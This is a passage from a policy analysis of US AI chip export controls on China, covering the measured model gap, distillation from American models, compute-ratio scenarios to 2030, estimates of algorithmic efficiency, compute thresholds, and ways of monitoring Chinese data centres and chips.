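Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the first chip controls, so it can't show whether the gap changed when the controls began. Even a longer record couldn't show how wide the gap would have been without them. For instance, if the American lead was about to grow, a steady gap would mean that something on the Chinese side, perhaps better methods or copying, had prevented that.

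A rough calculation helps to show how much a shortage of compute could explain. By Ansari's figures, leading systems' training compute doubles every six months, and Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months. Together, these trends double the leaders' effective compute every 3.4 months. If Chinese labs had the same methods and their compute grew at the same rate from a lower level, they would be behind by

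lag in months = 3.4 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute).

A twofold difference in compute gives a lag of 3.4 months, and a sixfold difference gives nearly nine. Rhodium Group projects a sixfold difference for 2027 if the United States does not tighten enforcement. The measured gap is four to eight months, which is somewhat shorter than the lag from a sixfold difference, but close enough that Chinese labs could have reached their current position without better methods than American labs.

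The gap does not reveal the effect of the controls, because that depends on what the ratio would have been without them. If it would have been three, the same formula gives a lag of 5.4 months, so the controls would have added about three and a half months. If it would have been six anyway, they added nothing. The formula is crude, because it treats a country's total compute as if it determined the size of one lab's training runs. It also assumes that new methods work equally well at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute, and that Chinese compute keeps growing as fast as American compute. If Chinese compute grew more slowly, the lag would lengthen every year.

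Copying can also produce a steady gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese labs learn largely from the outputs of new American models, their lag depends partly on how long it takes to collect and train on those outputs. Investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

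Those numbers don't match the quality of the companies' models very closely. Anthropic attributes far fewer exchanges to Moonshot, which made Kimi K3, or to DeepSeek, which made V4-Pro, than to Alibaba. The counts cover different periods and include only the copying Anthropic noticed, so they can't settle how much copying helped. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and notes that benchmarks cannot separate them from gains due to distillation.

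### What Chinese developers say

Chinese developers usually name chips as their main limit, from DeepSeek's founder, Liang, in 2024 to the companies that warned of delays in November 2026. They have a reason to exaggerate, because they would benefit from looser controls, but their behaviour supports the claim. Labs took the trouble and risk of renting chips abroad or obtaining restricted ones, which suggests that clever engineering was not an adequate substitute for more chips.

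Huawei's leaders describe the controls as an opportunity, but Huawei sells chips rather than buying them. The controls have therefore probably slowed Chinese model development somewhat, though a delay of either two months or a year would fit the evidence.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

The gap in compute between the United States and China may become much larger than it has been. In a December 2026 report, Rhodium Group compares all the AI compute installed in the United States with the compute available to Chinese firms from every source. In its first scenario, the United States makes a deal with China that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. In the second, the United States strictly enforces the rules on smuggling and renting chips and withdraws permission to sell the H200 to China.

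| American compute as a multiple of Chinese compute | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with Beijing | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement doubles the second scenario's ratio for 2027, from 6 to 12. By the formula above, this would eventually add about three and a half months to the gap between models. Labs that had relied on smuggled or rented chips could fall much further behind, because most of the lost compute would be theirs.

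The range for 2030 is wide because nobody knows how many chips Huawei and other Chinese companies will be able to make. Huawei's output in 2026 is worth less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, so its growth has little effect on the ratio at first but could be the main influence on it by the end of the decade. If Chinese production stays weak, strict enforcement gives the United States a lead more than three times as large as a deal would. If Chinese production grows strongly, the gap between the policies is smaller, with a ratio of 5 under strict enforcement and 3 under a deal.

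Comparing the policies within a single column assumes that American policy does not affect Chinese production. But Chinese companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips have more reason to buy from Huawei, and Beijing has more reason to subsidise it. If strict enforcement led to strong Chinese production and a deal would have left it weak, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 under either policy. Strict enforcement would then have given the United States a much larger lead than a deal in 2027, and perhaps for a year or two afterwards, but not in 2030.

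*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives a different estimate of the current ratio, about nine to one.

### Do the controls backfire?

The claim that controls backfire became popular when DeepSeek succeeded. A January 2025 Brookings Institution article, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), argued that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use limited compute more efficiently. Rhodium Group summarises a different argument from Jensen Huang, that tighter controls speed up China's move to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips.

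Huang's argument is the stronger of the two. American labs can use whatever DeepSeek publishes, but a domestic chip industry would remain in China and could eventually make the controls irrelevant. The rare-earth case also supports his argument, because the search for alternatives faded once supplies became cheap again.

One reply to Huang is that Beijing would probably keep funding its own chip industry even if Nvidia could sell freely. Another is that China's dependence on Nvidia is useful to Washington only if Washington is prepared to cut off supplies at some point, which would again push China towards its own chips. By then, Chinese labs would have had years of better hardware. Huang's case would be strong if Huawei were close to matching Nvidia in quality and volume, but the limits on chipmaking machines and memory make that unlikely before 2030.

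### Leaks and delayed effects

Supporters of the controls often answer that they work, but slowly, and that some restricted chips still get through. Chinese labs kept the chips they had bought before the rules tightened, and Nanos and colleagues estimate that China received more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted chips. On this view, the strong Chinese models from 2024 to 2026 reflect how much American hardware the labs still had, and the controls have not yet been fully tested.

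Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch of CSIS are more cautious. In a 2024 paper summarised in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, they warn that Chinese companies would smuggle, design American parts out of their products and find ways around the rules. They also warn that the controls would become "less effective as a longer-term barrier" and that American companies would lose revenue that pays for research. So far there is little sign of harm to research. In another CSIS study, Schumacher found no negative effect on innovation across thirty firms.

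Supporters of the controls can credit them when Chinese models fall behind and blame leaked chips when the models improve, so no result counts against the controls. They could avoid this by stating in advance what evidence would change their minds. With several routes for leaked chips closing at once, it would be strong evidence against their view if Chinese labs still kept to their earlier release plans through 2027. Leaks are also part of any real policy, so Washington has to judge the controls by the enforcement it can sustain.

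### Is a few months' delay worth more now?

Anthropic and others argue that a short delay could matter more in the next few years than ever before. They expect recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, to advance until models develop their successors without human help. If that happens within months and gives the leader a lasting advantage, even a small lead at the right moment could be decisive. Anthropic also supports limiting the speed of frontier development for safety. According to Rhodium Group, the reasoning is that the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too.

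Compute would matter more in such a period because AI researchers run on chips. A country with nine times as many chips could run about nine times as many equally capable AI researchers, and more experiments for them to work on. Parrack therefore argues that the real American advantage is compute rather than a research lead of a few months, and that the United States could slow its own development without losing its position. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies continue to compete. If three American companies shared a ninefold lead equally, each would have only three times as much compute as a single Chinese national project.

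The main reply to Anthropic, from Huang and others, is that self-improving AI is another step in ordinary development and will have gradual effects. If they are right, a few extra months of lead in 2027 would matter little more than in any other year, and the United States would have given up some of its influence over Chinese chip supply to get them. Anthropic also competes with Chinese labs and would gain commercially from their delay. But AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so Anthropic's forecast is less speculative than it was when the controls began. The advantage from strict enforcement would peak at about the right time if fully automated AI research arrived in 2028, but if it arrived after 2030, China might have enough chips of its own by then.

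## Are redirected paths harder to forecast and monitor?

Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 compare countries by their compute, and so do many forecasts of when Chinese labs will reach a given capability. Regulators also use compute to decide which models need oversight. Forecasters and regulators therefore need a fairly stable link between compute and capability, and a way to find out how much compute a lab has. New methods can change how much capability a given amount of compute produces, and domestic or smuggled chips can make a lab's compute harder to count.

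### Compute as a proxy

Before a model exists to be tested, its developer can estimate how many operations its training will take, and capability has tended to rise predictably with compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that governments can monitor chips more easily than data or algorithms, partly because so few companies make the best chips.

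The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The developer of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A US executive order from October 2023 required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, but the government revoked it in January 2025. Both rules relied on developers' own figures, and Ansari points out that neither government had set up an independent technical way to check them.

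By the usual rule of thumb, Huawei's Pangu Ultra took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2025, slightly more than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the threshold, although V4-Pro came out a year later and is far more capable. Reinforcement learning may have pushed V4-Pro's total above the threshold, but a regulator would have to rely on DeepSeek to find out.

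Forecasters usually multiply the growth in a lab's compute by the growth in algorithmic efficiency to get the growth in its effective compute. To forecast a whole country's progress, they also need to count its chips.

### A threshold three years later

Suppose training a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. If methods become three times as efficient every year, the requirement will fall by a factor of 27 in three years, to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If they become ten times as efficient every year, it will fall to 10²³ FLOP over the same period. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026), a paper about how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of the yearly efficiency gain that range from 3 to 60 times.

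| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | H800s needed for a 90-day run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | never | 37,500 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 25 months | 1,400 |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 12 months | 37 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 7 months | 1, for 16 days |

The last column assumes chips as fast as those that trained DeepSeek-V3. At three times a year, a regulator would have to lower the threshold to cover training runs about the size of V3's. At ten times a year, it would have to monitor anyone with a few dozen good chips, including many universities and small companies. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

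A regulator that wants to cover only the leading models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Ansari reports a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP because leading training runs have grown so quickly. Covering models that reach older capabilities with less compute requires lowering the threshold, so no single threshold can do both.

The table applies the same gain at every scale, but some of the measured gains probably appear only in large training runs. A group with 37 chips might therefore get much less than the tenfold rate implies.

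### From 1.6 to 60 times a year

The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works. MIRI grouped models by their scores on a set of benchmarks and measured how quickly the compute needed for each score fell. Sixty is an average across scores, weighted by the author's judgement. The median is 16, and the author expects about 20 for the coming year. One commenter on LessWrong thought the cost of reaching a benchmark score could plausibly fall by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but that these figures still overstated progress in algorithms.

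Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a much lower estimate, with the compute needed for a given capability falling by a factor of about 1.6 a year when the amount of data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, the capability in the example would still need 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, more than the European threshold. But much of what developers have learned is how to choose better data and a better model size, so fixing both excludes some real gains.

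In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho collects published estimates of gains in training-compute efficiency, which range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Too few models have both a known amount of training compute and comparable test scores to give a reliable estimate, and a few unusual pairs can distort the result. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that if two models released a month apart showed a fivefold saving, extending that rate over a year would give 5¹², or about 244 million.

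These estimates also measure different things. MIRI's "catch-up" rate measures progress toward a capability that some model already has, which a developer can reach partly by training on the better model's outputs. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early model made this way, which kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. A catch-up rate suits a regulator who worries that an existing capability will spread. It is probably too high for predicting when a Chinese lab will do something no model has done before, or how fast Chinese labs will catch up if American companies stop the copying.

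### How hidden chips distort the trend

Forecasters usually work out gains in efficiency by subtraction, because they cannot observe them directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. With growth rates in logarithms, its formula is

growth in capability = sensitivity × (growth in compute + growth in efficiency).

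Sensitivity is how much capability rises with compute when methods stay the same. The growth in efficiency is the growth in capability divided by the sensitivity, minus the growth in compute. This comes to about 3.5 times a year.

Observers who underestimate the growth in a lab's compute will therefore overestimate its gains in efficiency, and vice versa. Suppose a Chinese lab's models improve as if its effective compute had grown twelvefold in a year. Observers who think its compute doubled will conclude that its methods became six times as efficient. If smuggled or rented chips had in fact quadrupled its compute, its methods became only three times as efficient. This mistake matters most when the United States cuts off smuggling and rental. If the lab's compute then stops growing, the observers will expect a sixfold gain the next year, when they should expect about a threefold one.

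The 3.5 figure doesn't show whether Chinese labs are improving faster than others, because the calculation of growth in capability and compute leaves out Chinese models. The sensitivity comes from only two model families, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1. Ho notes a related problem in one of his own studies, which assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is least likely to hold for labs that a restriction has pushed onto a different path.

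Redirection also makes a count of chips less informative. Analysts usually convert different chips into a number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed, but that speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. Pilz and colleagues note that Nvidia's H20, the weaker chip designed for China, has only a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but runs some models about as well because its memory is fast. Huawei's 950PR has the opposite balance, with slower memory relative to its arithmetic speed. Using a single conversion rate was less misleading when almost everybody in China used Nvidia's best chips.

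This difficulty extends beyond restricted countries. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

### Finding Chinese data centres

Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimate that they found only 10 to 20 percent of China's capacity. Chinese announcements often leave out the type or number of chips, or give one total for several sites. The researchers think American controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive, especially those with smuggled chips, just as earlier sanctions probably led China to stop submitting new machines to the TOP500.

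But their coverage of the whole world is also only 10 to 20 percent. They found 3 percent of ByteDance's chips and none of Tencent's, but also less than 5 percent of Google's and none of Apple's. Their coverage of China showed no lasting fall after the controls began, going from 14 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. These percentages depend on a market research firm's estimate of China's total capacity, so they would miss any increase in secrecy that hid chips from that firm too. Still, there is no sign that Chinese companies' chips became much harder to find than American companies' chips. The difference is that American officials can ask Google for its figures, or pass a law that requires them.

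*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes an official Chinese total of 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing power by June 2025, about what 800,000 H100s could do at full speed. A national total can help forecast the country's progress, but a monitor also needs to know who controls the chips and whether enough of them are in one place for a large training run.

Satellites can reveal some of that without Chinese help. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when crews began clearing the land. The analysts judged that a building was in use when it looked complete and its cooling tower fans seemed to be turning. They estimated its power use from the cooling equipment, and its computing power from the chips Huawei probably had available. A local government notice helped them date when another building was completed. They estimate that by August 2026,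 three buildings held as much computing power as 81,000 H100s. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) put that at about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

According to TechSpot, such estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. Even at twice the estimate, Horinger would have only about a seventh of Colossus 2's capacity, so the image analysis is good enough to show that Huawei's flagship site is far behind. It would be much less useful for checking whether a site was just above or below a legal limit.

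Analysts also have to know where to look, and some data centres appear in no news report or database. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Heavy cooling equipment is a clue, because AI chips need it, and two of the three zones at Horinger have it. Infrared images may also help, because a data centre in constant use stays at nearly the same temperature all day.

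American sites are hard to find too. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's map of large data centres covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI compute in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its analysts use satellite images, building permits and company statements, and include smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make the map more balanced.

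Satellite images can't show whose model is running inside a building. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. At about half an H100 each, they would match all the computing power at Horinger today. DeepSeek reportedly wants the chips for answering users and has no current plans to train on them. Outsiders' only source for this is unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and satellite images could not confirm it.

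### Chips that leave no foreign sales record

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 percent of China's AI compute, so outsiders could get a good idea of how much China had from Nvidia's accounts. Huawei makes and sells its chips in China, so no foreign company or customs office records the sales. Smuggled chips are also hard to track, because Nvidia records a legal sale to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore but not the later shipment to China.

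Plans for international agreements on AI rely heavily on chip sales records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes locating the world's AI chips mainly through several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Huawei's records would be as useful as Nvidia's if Beijing joined the agreement and ordered Huawei to hand them over. Without Beijing's cooperation, inspectors would have to rely on satellite images and other indirect evidence.

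Some proposals would use the chips to do the monitoring. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100s already contain counters that track operations and network traffic, which were designed for finding faults but could be adapted for monitoring. The existing counters would be easy to tamper with, and a secure version would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. In either case, the chipmaker has to build in the mechanism. The US government could require Nvidia to do that, or to make its chips report their location, but it has no such power over Huawei. Any future American rule of this kind would therefore not cover Chinese labs that have switched from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips.

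Restricting chip rentals could also make Chinese AI development harder to monitor. Barnett recommends that governments limit small buyers' chip purchases and offer them remote access instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large data centres that are easy to monitor. A Chinese lab that trains a model on rented chips in Johor leaves bills, usage records and power readings with an operator that American officials can question. The November 2026 rule makes such rentals much harder. It may slow Chinese labs, but if they move the work to Huawei's chips in Inner Mongolia, American officials will lose access to such records.

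Even basic facts then have to be pieced together from scattered evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses a leaked transcript, technical papers and supply-chain data to examine what DeepSeek could have done with its reported chips. It also considers whether the food-delivery company Meituan could have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, as Meituan says it did.

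### Iraq's old-fashioned enrichment

Nuclear inspectors once missed a secret Iraqi programme to enrich uranium because it used a method few people expected. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected Iraq's declared sites. The secret programme began after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Iraq could not easily buy the most modern equipment because supplier countries restricted it. One method it chose was electromagnetic enrichment, which the United States had used during the Second World War and then largely abandoned as inefficient. Much of the science was public, and Iraq could make or buy many of the parts without attracting attention.

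Western governments were watching mainly for newer methods. They knew of the main site but did not recognise its purpose. They learned of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. A defector described it, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away, and Iraq admitted to it that July.

An AI rival may likewise make progress by a method that observers have dismissed as obsolete or inferior. Observers who look only for Nvidia's newest chips, or for training runs above a fixed number of operations, could miss a lab that uses many weak chips or needs less compute.

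By 1991 Iraq had enriched far too little uranium for a bomb, so the comparison doesn't show that a redirected rival loses no time. Iraq was also breaking a treaty, which gave it a reason to hide everything, and an outdated enrichment method appealed to it partly because it helped keep the program secret. Chinese AI companies want customers and publish much of their work, so the history is a better guide to a secret military project than to DeepSeek or Moonshot.

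Inefficient methods can also be easier to detect. Huawei's systems need more chips and more than twice as much electricity as Nvidia's to do the same work, so they require larger buildings, more cooling towers and thicker power lines. Iraq's plant was also large, but its size didn't help anyone identify it until they knew what to look for.

After 1991 the IAEA gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows from the agency's practice and suggests checking building designs for hidden rooms, studying the records of companies that supply data centres, and inspecting suspicious sites. These measures require an agreement. China has not promised to declare its data centres, so today nobody has the right to inspect them.

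### What outsiders can still see

Chinese labs have made one kind of monitoring much easier. When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model's parameters, anybody with enough chips can run the model, test it and examine its internals. Will DePue found the traces of Blackwell chips in V4 and Kimi K3 this way, which satellite images could not have shown. The labs' technical reports also describe their methods in more detail than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google now offer. If the controls did strengthen the Chinese turn to open models, they made the best Chinese models easier to examine, though they also made the hardware harder to observe.

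This openness is voluntary, however. A company can publish a weaker model and keep its best one private, or stop publishing. The Chinese government could also order labs not to disclose models with military uses, which are the ones foreign governments most want to know about.

Domestic chips may also be easier to count than smuggled ones. Almost all of Huawei's advanced production depends on SMIC and a few sources of high-bandwidth memory, while smuggled Nvidia chips pass through many small companies in several countries. Barnett thinks it is much easier to track new chips as they leave a few factories than to find chips that have already been sold. Huawei also publishes its plans for future chips, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) uses them to project the company's progress to 2030.

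Outsiders still disagree about how many chips Huawei could make. This hardly affects today's comparison with Nvidia, since Huawei would be far behind even at twice the estimated output. It will matter more if production grows quickly. The number of factories to monitor is also rising. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei is building its own, and that some of them are not under export controls.

Barnett argues that controls on chipmaking machines make monitoring easier because they keep production in a few places. That is true while the controls limit China's chipmaking. But they also give China its strongest reason to build its own complete supply chain, and if it succeeds, that chain will be closed to foreign inspectors.

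### Testing the models instead

A government that mainly wants to know what a model can do could test it and ignore how much compute its training used. The American and British government institutes already do this with Chinese models. Counting Moonshot's chips would not have revealed Kimi K3's weakness at exploiting software flaws. Tests work equally well for a model trained on Ascend chips, on smuggled chips or by a new method, so redirection does little to weaken them.

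However, tests can start only after training, and once a lab has published a model's parameters, nobody can recall them. Barnett wants governments to act before a dangerous model exists, partly because no developer can prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy. Forecasts based on compute are unreliable, but they can give years of warning.

A test on release day can also underestimate a model. Jin and colleagues compared official open models with versions that other developers had trained further. In every size class, the best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the original, and the improvement was largest for small models. A safety institute would have to keep testing and could never be sure it had found the strongest version.

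Developers can train for a particular benchmark, and Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, which makes it hard to translate a score into a level of risk. Both problems affect American models too, but a foreign government is much more likely to get a confidential look at an unreleased model from an American company than from a Chinese lab. Britain's institute gets such access by agreement with developers.

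Prices are another public sign of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But competition, cheaper hardware and better methods all lower prices, so observers cannot tell from a Chinese lab's price cut whether the lab has found a better method, bought subsidised chips or decided to sell at a loss.

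### Would forecasts be better without restrictions?

Most of the uncertainty about algorithmic progress would remain even without compute restrictions. Published estimates of that progress disagreed widely even for models whose makers faced no restrictions, partly because leading American companies stopped revealing their training compute. Labs everywhere would still have reasons to save compute, copy better models and use more of their compute for reinforcement learning.

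Suppose the controls raise the yearly gain in efficiency from three times to four, which would be a large effect. After three years, the 10²⁶ FLOP capability in the example would require 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.7 × 10²⁴, a difference of a little more than a factor of two. Over the same period, the estimated requirement differs by a factor of 37 depending on whether the normal yearly gain is three times or ten. A regulator who worries about falling thresholds should therefore worry about algorithmic progress in general, most of which probably has little to do with export controls.

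Chinese labs' hardware, by contrast, would be easier to monitor without the controls. Chinese companies would have little reason to smuggle chips, and Nvidia would probably still supply most of their compute. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the controls, calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Nvidia sold them openly, its order book would show most of the computing power Chinese labs had, but the labs would also have far more of it.
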